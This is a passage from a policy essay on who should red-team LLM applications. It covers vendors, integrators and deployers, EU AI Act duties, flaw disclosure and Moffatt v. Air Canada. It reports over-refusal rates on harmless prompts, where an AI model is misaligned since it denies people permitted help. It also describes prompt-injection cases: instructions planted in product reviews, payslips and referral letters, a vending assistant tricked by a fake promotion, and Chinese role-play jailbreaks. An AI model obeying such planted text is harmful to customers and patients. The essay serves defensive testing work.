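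A deployer may also be unable to fix the refusals it finds. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals by the model from blocks by the vendor's filters. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4 percent before Claude Opus 5 could complete an answer, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. Rewriting the system prompt is unlikely to change the classifier's decisions. When Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models they tried.

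For this reason, a deployer should test for over-refusal before committing to a model. The 649 ordinary questions in the Bloomberg study are a good example to follow. People who know the work write requests that the application must answer, and every refusal counts as a failure. If the application refuses none of 649 such requests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5 percent on its refusal rate for similar requests.

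### Could vendors publish these tests?

Vendors could do much of this work once for everyone. They could hire bankers, nurses and Khmer speakers, publish separate results for each field and language, and spread the cost over thousands of customers. A small deployer without a Khmer speaker on its staff would gain the most. Public tests such as *MinorBench* and *JMedEthicBench* already show that specialised testing is feasible for children's requests and Japanese medical ethics. A financial test could check whether a model recommends shares when the system prompt forbids it, and a Khmer test could check whether the model gives up secrets too easily in Khmer.

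Such tests would still have to assume a typical bank or hospital. The Bloomberg study shows how much the risk of giving advice varies even between financial firms, and a model that passes a test written for investment managers could get a broker into trouble. The vendor also can't test for leaks of confidential information without knowing which information is confidential. A bank can't hand over its deal files for a public benchmark, but it can plant invented secrets in a copy of its own system and check whether the system reveals them.

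Some failures depend on facts that change from day to day. In Singapore, one participant told the vending machine assistant that a "Happy Friday" promotion had cut all prices by 90 percent, and it sold a soft drink for ten cents. The sale was wrong only because the operator had announced no such promotion. If the furniture retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, refusing a refund on day 45 becomes an error, and the vendor will not know about the change.

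## Dividing the testing by who can see and fix the fault

A furniture retailer that extends its returns period knows at once that its assistant is giving customers the wrong deadline. But if it bought the assistant from an integrator, it may be unable to change the instructions that contain the deadline. Who is responsible for the error depends on which of four questions one is asking:

1. Who is able to detect the fault?
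2. Who is able to fix it?
3. Who knows best how much harm it does?
4. Who has to answer for it to the people it harms?

Different parties may be best placed to detect a fault, fix it, judge its harm and answer for it. Suppose a stranger plants instructions in a product review, and the assistant then reveals a customer's new address. The integrator can detect this because its logs record the assistant looking up an order that did not belong to the person asking. The vendor can fix the underlying weakness by training the model to ignore instructions in reviews, although the integrator can also restrict the lookup. The customer knows best how harmful the leak is, because she moved to get away from a former partner. She will hold the retailer responsible, regardless of the vendor's and integrator's legal liability.

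Knowledge is just as scattered in real supply chains. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, observes that model vendors know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use the models. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less skilled than the vendor, and the organisations that use the result know their own purposes but may never hear of weaknesses found further up the chain. A company may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when several companies' components interact.

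Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible in law, but also hold each supplier accountable according to its contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Testing raises the narrower question of who must do the work before anyone is harmed.

### A division by type of fault

The earliest party in the chain that can both provoke a fault and recognise it should test for it first, so that later parties don't repeat the work. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024) estimates that a fictional social media service would need 143 person-days to test a chatbot for one kind of harm, content about eating disorders. If 1,000 deployers each spent that long finding the same fault in the same model, they would use 143,000 person-days, or about 650 working years of 220 days. But the retailer still has to test its own refund rule, because a vendor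 would not recognise a wrong refund.

Whoever controls the faulty component is responsible for repairing it. When two parties can act, the one closer to the user can often limit the damage quickly while the other removes the cause. Whoever makes a change should retest afterward, and so should anyone whose earlier results depended on the changed part.

An organisation can be answerable for a fault without running every test itself. The retailer will never test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, but it should be able to name the organisation that did.

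The table applies these rules to seven kinds of fault. A deployer that builds its own application also does the integrator's share.

| Fault | Who tests first | Who can fix it | Who must retest after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Vendor, with outside specialists | Vendor | Vendor, for each new model or safeguard; anyone who fine-tunes the model |
| General jailbreaks | Vendor | Vendor, in the model; integrator, with filters | Vendor, for a new model; integrator, for a new model, prompt or filter |
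| System-prompt leakage | Author of the prompt | Author, by leaving secrets out; vendor can make leaks rarer | Author, for a new prompt or model |
| Leakage of the deployer's data | Integrator; deployer, for files and permissions it sets | Whoever controls access to the data | Whoever changes the files, permissions or connectors; integrator, for a new model |
| Misuse of tools | Integrator | Integrator, through permissions and approvals; vendor, through training | Integrator, for a new tool or model; deployer, if it grants new permissions |
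| Sector-specific harm | Deployer, with people who know the field | Integrator, in prompts and filters; deployer, in its files and procedures | Deployer, for new rules, users or models |
| Faults in surrounding software | Whoever builds or runs the component | The same party or its supplier | Whoever updates the component |

A vendor can train its models to keep system prompts secret, but only a prompt's author knows whether it contains a supplier's confidential discount or just a request to be polite. The author can also make the most reliable fix, which is to leave out anything that would do harm if a customer read it.

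The table works best for faults with a clear location, which some faults lack. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical employee who tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another supplier's service classifies the case as a crisis, a model writes a crisis response, and the company receives a formal report about an employee who had a stressful week. Every supplier could test its own component and find nothing wrong. Someone therefore has to test the assembled product from the first message to the final action, and the integrator is usually the only party that can observe most of the steps.

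### The cloud providers' schemes

Cloud companies had to divide security work with their customers long before they sold access to AI models. Microsoft has extended its "shared responsibility model" to AI by separating three layers. The platform includes the model and its built-in safety systems, the application includes plugins and data connections, and usage covers how people work with the product. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. A customer that buys Copilot still has to manage how people use it and secure its own data. A customer that builds on models hosted by Microsoft must also secure its application, and one that brings its own model must secure that too.

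Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sorts customers into five scopes by how much of the system they own. The examples below are from AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, and the last column applies the division by type of fault.

| Scope | Example | What the organisation should test first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer app | An employee uses a public chatbot for marketing ideas | Harm specific to its own work |
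| 2. Enterprise app | A purchased scheduling program drafts agendas | The same, plus leaks through files and permissions it controls |
| 3. Pre-trained model | A support chatbot uses Claude and the company's own data | Also system-prompt leakage, misuse of tools and its own software |
| 4. Fine-tuned model | A medical model summarises patient records | Also jailbreaks and lost refusals on dangerous subjects |
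| 5. Self-trained model | A company trains a model to make slow-motion video | All seven faults, where they apply |

AWS tells customers in the first two scopes to assess the supplier's risks and how the supplier handles them. It tells customers from the third scope on to do their own threat modelling, including for prompt injection. This agrees with the table of faults, in which an organisation that builds more has more to test.

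The two schemes are less helpful once a customer has found a fault, because they start from the layers or the type of product. Prompt injection can involve all three of Microsoft's layers. The application puts the planted review in the model's input, the model obeys it, and an employee approves the refund. A customer can also have more than one provider. A retailer that uses Claude through AWS depends on AWS for the service and on Anthropic for the model.

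The amount a customer builds is also a poor guide to how much damage the product can do. A purchased agent that can pay invoices may need more testing than a chatbot built in-house that only answers questions. AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* instead sorts agents into four scopes by how independently they act and how closely people oversee them. Microsoft also has a separate responsibility model for agents.

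### Five hard cases

Suppose the integrator finds that a certain wording in a review makes the retailer's assistant obey the review, and that only more training of the model would fix this. Before blaming the model, the integrator should try the same text on it with a minimal system prompt and no other documents, then restore the application's parts one at a time. If the attack works on the stripped-down version, the vendor has a fault to fix. If it works only when two parts are combined, the cause is harder to assign. Neumann and Singh compare such systems to a blended soup, in which a bad taste may come from a combination of ingredients. Either way, the integrator should not wait for an answer before taking reviews out of the assistant's input or requiring approval for refunds. It can also keep the attack as a test to rerun when the vendor releases a new version.

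A vendor can also change a hosted model without telling its customers, who then do not know that they should retest. If the vendor offers fixed versions, the integrator can choose one and test its successor before switching, though the vendor's filters may still change. Without fixed versions, the integrator has to look for changes itself. Suppose it runs the same 200 attacks every week, about 2 percent normally succeed, and it investigates whenever nine or more do. If an update raises the success rate to 6 percent, a single week's run will trigger an investigation about 85 percent of the time. If nothing has changed, a run will trigger a false alarm about 2 percent of the time, or roughly once a year. These figures assume independent attempts, and the method can only detect changes in behaviour that the 200 attacks test.

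Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. Fine-tuning one moves much of the vendor's work to the deployer, because even harmless training data can make a model less safe. Few deployers can assess dangerous capabilities, but deployers can compare how often the original and the fine-tuned model refuse the same harmful requests. This comparison addresses the retailer's more likely problem, since training on furniture transcripts is unlikely to teach a model biology but may weaken its refusals. The retailer should also record exactly which model it started from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that dependencies between models are often implicit and poorly tracked, so the original developer may have no way to warn people who use altered copies.

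A retailer that buys a finished assistant may not be allowed to see its system prompt. AWS describes the customer of such a product as controlling its own data and the provider as controlling everything else. The retailer can still attack the assistant using its own customers' questions, files and permissions, and it is the best judge of the answers. It may learn that the assistant gives improper refunds without learning why, and it cannot fix the prompt. The integrator should give the retailer a test copy of the product, a contact for reporting faults, and notice of changes to the prompt or model. Publishing the whole prompt can be unwise because, as Neumann and Singh point out, revealing safety instructions can help attackers design jailbreaks. An integrator could show the prompt to an independent tester instead. Until the retailer has evidence from such testing, it can limit the risk by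 choosing which files and accounts to connect.

When one company is both vendor and deployer, as OpenAI is with its dots, it can test the whole product and fix any part of it, though its users may still know more about the harm. The company loses a check that separate firms provide, because nobody outside has to be satisfied with the model before it goes into the product. Outside testers can restore some of that independence. The company's model team and product team also need to agree on who tests what, since each may assume the other has tested for a fault. If the company has other customers for the same model and fixes a weakness by rewriting its own product's system prompt, as Anthropic did for claude.ai, it should tell those customers about the weakness and the new wording.

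### Reporting faults to vendors and other deployers

In several of these cases, the party that finds a fault has to report it to another party that can fix it. Conventional software has an established process for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a weakness to the software's maker and gives it time to respond before anyone publishes the details. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a similar process for machine learning models.

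AI developers and other organisations have since opened many reporting channels, but these are poorly connected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know about the existing channels or could not tell which one applied. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, so a person who found a fault affecting several models had to supply overlapping information in different formats. The paper also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

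Such sharing would help because attacks often transfer between models, as Dziemian and colleagues found. An integrator that reports an injection only to its own vendor may leave deployers of other models exposed.

The developers that Longpre and colleagues consulted said that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name. Claude, for example, is available through Anthropic's website, through its API and inside other companies' products, and may behave differently in each. A deployer that does not know which model its assistant uses cannot write a good report, even if it tests carefully.

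For the retailer's planted review, reporting could go as follows:

1. The retailer records the review, the customer's question, the answer and any tool calls, along with how many attempts succeeded out of how many. It removes real customers' details.
2. The integrator adds the model version, interface and settings, and checks whether the attack works without the application and in its other customers' products.
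3. The integrator reports the attack to the vendor if the model obeys the review on its own, and to other vendors or a coordinating body if other models do too.
4. While the vendor works on a fix, the integrator tells its other customers how to limit the damage, for instance by keeping reviews out of the assistant's input. It does not have to send them the text of the attack.
5. The vendor announces the fix, and the integrator reruns the original attack along with its ordinary tests. Majumdar and colleagues stress this step because a fix can introduce new problems.

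Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, to reduce the work of sending the same report to several places. Its form has six required fields and asks further questions only where they apply. The form accepts faults that involve no attacker, so the retailer could also use it to report a model that misleads ordinary customers. The system then produces a machine-readable report. If the report names a particular model, the system suggests the relevant developers, security bodies and incident databases, and the reporter decides which to send it to.

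There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI gets faults fixed sooner. Security researchers tried early versions of the form with flaws they had already found, and their comments improved it, but Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates and response times to later research. They also leave for later the faults that spread through fine-tuning or products built on another company's API, the faults that integrators and deployers most need to trace.

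Vendors should also share information with deployers. In Ofcom's fictional exercise, the social media service asks the model's developer about known weaknesses before it designs its tests, and sends the developer its report afterwards. Asking first can keep the service from using its 143 person-days on faults that someone else has already found.

### Can small deployers do their share?

The strongest objection to this division is that it gives organisations work because they are close to the harm, even if they cannot do it. A furniture shop with 15 employees has no security team, cannot inspect the model and may not see its own assistant's system prompt. An exercise on the scale of Ofcom's would take about 65 percent of one employee's working year and test for only one kind of harm. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that model providers generally have more technical expertise and resources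 than the organisations that build or use AI systems. If the shop skips the tests, its customers bear the risk, while the vendor and integrator can claim that testing was the shop's job. Reed and colleagues warn that placing the full burden on any one party makes that party liable for things it neither knows about nor controls.

Integrators can take over much of the testing. If one sells the same assistant to 200 furniture shops, an exercise of 143 person-days works out to about 0.7 person-days per shop. Each shop could then spend a day or two testing its own refund rules and products. This works well as long as the shops' assistants are similar, but one shop may connect a payment system that the others do not use. Integrators can also be small, and they have a commercial reason to call the shared test sufficient. A shop should at least ask which configuration the integrator tested.

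Shared tests also lower the cost. The UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a platform with prompt collections and ready-made code, and Singapore's AI Verify programme offers a catalogue of tests for language models. A retailers' association could add scenarios about refunds, deliveries and unsafe furniture. However, fixed tests become outdated as attackers find new methods, and a shop still needs someone to adapt the scenarios to its own rules and judge the answers.

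Ofcom argues that most small firms could run a useful exercise within their budgets, perhaps with one person looking at a handful of harms. Such an exercise can catch frequent faults, but even if 50 attempts produce no failures, the failure rate could still be almost 6 percent.

Ofcom considers application testing particularly important when model developers do not share their full results, which suggests that deployers could concentrate on what is specific to their products if vendors disclosed more. A vendor could publish the configurations it tested, the weaknesses it has not fixed and the date of every change. But it has good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, and a shopkeeper may not be able to interpret a long system card. Integrators would have to turn the card into specific advice, such as not to let the assistant open links in reviews.

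A small deployer can also reduce what it has to test. Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products such as Copilot, build on a hosted model only if those do not meet their needs, and develop their own models only if they have deep expertise. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells these products, but they do require less skill from the customer. However, a deployer that buys a finished product usually sees less of how it works and so depends more on the supplier's evidence.

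The party nearest the fault should not have to pay for all the testing, and this division doesn't require it to. The shop's staff may be the only people who can recognise a wrong refund, but the integrator can supply the test copy, run the attacks and charge all its customers a share of the cost. If nobody can afford to test the refund tool, the shop can leave it switched off and have its employees issue the refunds.

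## What laws, standards and contracts require of each party

The law assigns testing by the capability of the model and the kind of application, not by who can see and fix a fault. The EU's AI Act requires vendors of the most capable models to adversarially test them, and builders of certain applications to test those applications. It does not require a shop to red-team a chatbot that answers questions about sofas, but the shop may still have to compensate a customer whom the chatbot misleads.

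### Who is a "provider"

The AI Act distinguishes "providers" from "deployers", as defined in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal purposes. The company that builds an application and the model vendor are therefore both providers, but they have different duties.

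The furniture retailer's role depends on how it obtained its assistant.

| How the retailer obtained its assistant | Its role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Built it on a vendor's model for its own website | Provider and deployer |
| Paid an integrator to build it and launched it under the retailer's name | Provider and deployer |
| Subscribes to a product that carries the integrator's name | Deployer; the integrator is the provider |

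In the second case, the retailer could legally be the provider of an AI system without ever having read its system prompt. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, which is closer to how companies work. Even these four roles may be too simple, since CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act.

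### What model vendors must test and disclose

The Act's clearest red-teaming duty is in *Article 55*. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities and could spread through the many products built on it. These providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. According to *Recital 114*, an explanatory passage in the Act, they should do this particularly before a model's first release, using internal or independent external testers as appropriate.

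Article 55 requires a narrower range of tests than most vendors run themselves. A vendor could comply without measuring how often its model refuses harmless questions or leaks a system prompt, unless the fault is relevant to a systemic risk. The article does not apply to general-purpose models without systemic risk, so an integrator that chooses a smaller model cannot assume that anyone was legally required to red-team it.

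The European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers general-purpose models more broadly, requires a provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first describes the model's training and testing and includes its evaluation results. The provider must give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal obligations.

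Article 53 mentions evaluation results only in the documentation for the authorities. An integrator may therefore learn that a model is weak against injected instructions without learning which attacks the vendor tried or how often they worked. The vendor can also withhold trade secrets. A retailer that buys a finished assistant has no claim to these documents, because it isn't building a model into anything. The documentation duties do not apply to open-source models whose weights and other key details are public, unless those models pose systemic risk.

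### When a fine-tuner takes on a vendor's duties

A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model rarely becomes its provider. Under the guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuners often don't know that figure. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

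Suppose the furniture retailer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) from old service transcripts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this would take about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Even the lower fallback threshold is about 70,000 times as high.

The computing power used to fine-tune a model is a poor measure of how much safety it loses. Qi and colleagues undid most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with only ten harmful examples, which takes far less than a third of the computing power used to train a model. The Commission has a reasonable defence, since a lower threshold would make thousands of small firms write copyright policies and training-data summaries for models they had barely changed. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*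 explains that fine-tuners above the threshold have to document only their modification, although anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model to that extent takes on all the systemic-risk duties. But if the retailer stays below the threshold, it can fine-tune away a model's refusals with no duty under the model rules to check them afterwards.

### High-risk applications

The duties on applications mostly concern systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An assistant that answers questions about sofas is unlikely to be one. But if the retailer also sells furniture on credit and uses an AI system to evaluate people's creditworthiness, that use is listed in Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses.

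Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to test the system before release "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For instance, the provider might decide in advance that instructions hidden in a customer's documents may change at most 0.5 percent of credit decisions. To support that limit with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 600 independent attempts, none of which changed a decision.

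Article 15 requires the system to resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article seems to cover an applicant who hides "approve this loan" in white text on a payslip.

Unlike Article 55, neither article uses the term "adversarial testing", and the provider can choose its methods. But a provider probably couldn't show that its system resists the payslip attack without trying it. A preset threshold also suits systematic measurement, so the provider of the credit system will probably need a red team to find the attacks and then a larger test to measure how often they work.

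Under Article 13, a retailer that buys a high-risk system must receive instructions that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity found in testing, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. The articles on high-risk systems give no similar right to a retailer that buys an ordinary customer assistant.

If the retailer only uses the credit system, Article 26 applies to it as a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the retailer has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must report serious incidents immediately. None of these duties requires the retailer to test the system by attacking it.

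Under Article 27, a retailer that uses AI to assess credit must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment lists the groups the system could affect and the specific harms they might suffer. The retailer can take much of this from the provider's information and complete the assessment without running a test. Testing the system with a few dozen applications from invented customers, identical except for nationality or age, would make the assessment much better.

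### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer can take on a provider's duties without building anything. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this can happen:

1. The customer puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

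The retailer could do the third by accident. If it subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot to write product descriptions, and its finance team starts using the chatbot to decide who gets credit, the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet the requirements of Articles 9 and 15 for a product it did not build. Fine-tuning far below the Commission's computing threshold could also be a substantial modification if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance.

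*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 25 of the AI Act. Where relevant, the original provider must now give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and provide targeted technical access, including for testing. This comes close to what an application's red team needs.

However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the chatbot's terms could be enough. The exception is reasonable, since a company should not have to support uses it has ruled out. But if the finance team overlooked that sentence, the retailer would have all the provider's duties and no right to the original provider's help.

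Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and other components to sign written agreements that specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. CERRE points out that this requirement covers suppliers of inputs as well as the operators that the Act names. The rule exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The retailer that builds a credit assistant on a hosted model can therefore insist on such an agreement, though the Act leaves the two companies to decide how much access is enough. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts.

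### Which duties apply when

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The table follows the amended Act, including *Article 113* as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date of application | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' testing and documentation (Articles 53 and 55) |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
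| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as credit assessment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in certain regulated products |

The last two dates also apply to Article 25, so until December 2027, a company that turns a chatbot into a credit assessor cannot use that article to demand a list of known failures.

An integrator that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus does not settle whether replacing the underlying AI model counts as a significant change. There is a strong case that it should, because a new model can alter how an application responds to almost any attack.

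### Ordinary applications

The testing duties in Articles 9, 15 and 55 do not cover the assistant that answers questions about sofas. Like other deployers and providers, the retailer must take measures to help its staff understand AI, but this duty does not include testing.

Of the Act's provisions, the new ban on intimate images and child sexual abuse material comes closest to requiring the builder of an ordinary application to red-team it. Suppose the retailer's website lets customers upload a photo of their living room and see how a sofa would look in it. If customers can also get the tool to undress someone in the photo, the retailer may be breaking the law even though it never intended this. The ban covers systems where such an output is foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, adequate safeguards must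 demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, including when users try to get around the safeguards in foreseeable ways. The retailer can hardly demonstrate this unless someone has tested those workarounds.

Testers can break the law when they test for child sexual abuse material. The Omnibus treats such red teaming as legitimate, but this depends on defences in national criminal law. A company should get legal advice in each country before anyone attempts such a test. Most companies will be safer checking whether the tool refuses requests for sexual images of invented people who are clearly adults, and leaving tests for child sexual abuse material to specialists with legal authority.

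In the United States, state laws on frontier AI likewise do not cover ordinary applications. Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act are aimed at developers of frontier models, not at shops that use them. NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, has a wider audience and recommends red teaming, but it is voluntary unless something else makes it binding, such as a contract in which the integrator promises the retailer to follow it. A court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might also consider whether it followed well-known guidance, though following the profile would not guarantee a favorable ruling.

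### A wrong answer about a refund

A deployer with no duty to test its chatbot can still be liable for what the chatbot tells people. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, but its answer linked to a page stating that customers could not claim after their trip. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

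In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because of an answer from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

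The decision leaves most of a deployer's questions unanswered. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so the case may not have involved a foundation model. Rivers did not consider whether a supplier shared the blame, or explain what testing would have amounted to reasonable care. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but lost that argument because it had not submitted them. A company that proved it had a clear disclaimer might do better.

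*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and in a message to fellow legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Both parties appeared without outside lawyers, and courts elsewhere would apply their own law. But the reasoning rests on the ordinary idea that a business should take care over what it tells its customers, and does not depend on how the chatbot worked. The furniture retailer would be unwise to count on a different result if its assistant promised a refund after 60 days instead of 30.

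### What the contract has to settle

For an ordinary application, the retailer's access to information and testing depends mostly on its contracts. It needs permission to attack, because even a small test may pass through systems owned by the integrator, the vendor and a cloud company. Any of these companies' terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and the vendor's monitoring may not distinguish a tester from a real attacker. If the vendor then suspends the account, the retailer's customers can't use the assistant.

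A general statement that the customer is responsible for testing does not permit every kind of test. The retailer should use a separate test account and get the integrator's written consent, specifying the accounts, dates, methods and any targets that are off limits. The integrator should confirm that its agreement with the vendor allows it to give this consent, because it cannot waive the vendor's rules.

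A contract can also shift the cost of a failure through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another. An indemnity limited to copyright claims would not help the retailer if the assistant promised an improper refund, and one that excludes customers who change the system prompt might stop applying after the first prompt update. The retailer should also check whether the contract makes it cover the supplier's losses. A customer could still sue a retailer that has an indemnity from the integrator, but the retailer could then recover some of the money if the integrator could pay.

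A fair allocation would make each party cover losses from the parts it controls. The integrator would cover losses from faults in a system prompt that the retailer cannot see, and the retailer would cover losses from outdated files that it supplied. Under the Act, a customer that puts its name on someone else's high-risk system normally becomes the provider, but the parties can agree by contract to divide the obligations differently.

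A shop with 15 employees is unlikely to get any of this from a large vendor, which will offer standard terms. The mismatch between duty and ability is greatest for such a shop. It has to answer to its customers but has no legal right to see the test results that the vendor must provide to the authorities. An integrator serving 200 shops has more bargaining power and could negotiate once for all of them. If the AI Office publishes its model terms, integrators could also use them for ordinary applications, although neither side would have to accept them.

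Some useful tests need no special access. An Air Canada employee who asked the chatbot about bereavement fares and followed the link in its answer might have found, before Moffatt did, that the linked page contradicted the answer.

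## Scoping an application's red teaming from its use cases

An Air Canada employee could have found the chatbot's mistake within minutes, but only by thinking to ask about bereavement fares. An application can fail in far more ways than its testers have time to try, so a team has to choose which questions, documents and actions to test. The best place to start is with what people will use the application for. The procedure below combines official guidance from Singapore and Japan with Microsoft's advice to customers who build on the models it hosts:

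1. List the use cases.
2. For each one, list the data, the tools, the users and anyone else it affects.
3. Write a threat model for each way it could do harm.
4. Rank the threats by severity and likelihood.
5. Set a pass mark for each threat.
6. Choose which layers of the system to test.
7. Explore freely first, then test the chosen threats.
8. Retest after changes.

Singapore's guidance, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), is voluntary and covers five risks: inaccurate or invented answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. Version 1.10 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps, from getting management's approval to checking that fixes worked.

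### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic is about to introduce an assistant that an integrator built on a vendor's model. The assistant answers patients' questions from the clinic's leaflets, books appointments, and summarises referral letters from other doctors.

| Use case | Users | What the assistant reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions | Patients and relatives, on the website | Leaflets that the clinic has approved | Nothing |
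| Booking appointments | Patients who have logged in | The calendar and the patient's messages | Appointments |
| Summarising referral letters | Doctors and receptionists | Letters from outside doctors, some of them uploaded by patients | The summary and suggested urgency in the patient's record |

The assistant can also harm people who never use it. A patient may wait too long for treatment because the assistant misread her letter, and another may lose an appointment because it moved the wrong booking. When judging severity, IMDA therefore considers the effect on everyone involved, especially children, elderly people and other vulnerable people.

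The people who do the work should help fill in this table. A receptionist may know that patients often upload photographs of their letters, which the integrator's system diagram might not show.

### Internal users, outside documents

To show how to pick out the relevant risks, IMDA uses the example of a medical chatbot that summarises medical histories and advises on how urgently patients need care. IMDA treats inaccuracy and bias as concerns, but suggests that data leakage and adversarial prompts may matter less because only staff use the chatbot.

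This is reasonable for an application that reads only what the staff have written. Fewer people can type into it, and an employee who attacks it risks being caught. The clinic's letter summaries are also for staff only, but the letters come from outside. A patient who wants to be seen sooner could add a line of white text to his letter before uploading it. EchoLeak worked the same way, through a stranger's email to an assistant that only employees could use.

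Staff can also be the attackers. In 2025 the testing firm Vulcan tried to extract confidential product specifications from a manufacturer's internal chatbot. According to IMDA, the chatbot's safeguards could hold in English but failed in Chinese, and role play was the most effective form of attack.

IMDA's more detailed guidance is better than its example. In it, IMDA tells testers to find every outside source an application reads, plant hostile instructions in a few documents, and then make an ordinary request that causes the application to open those documents. IMDA also recommends a few simple tests for risks that seem unimportant. To judge how exposed its assistant is, the clinic should ask who can write the text the assistant reads, as well as who can log in.

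### Ranking six threats

The white-text threat model could read: "A patient adds hidden instructions to his referral letter and uploads it through his ordinary account. The assistant marks a routine case as urgent, and a sicker patient waits longer." This is specific enough for a tester to know what to build.

Some threats have no attacker. For example, an honest letter may mention on its third page that the patient has been coughing up blood, and the summary may leave this out.

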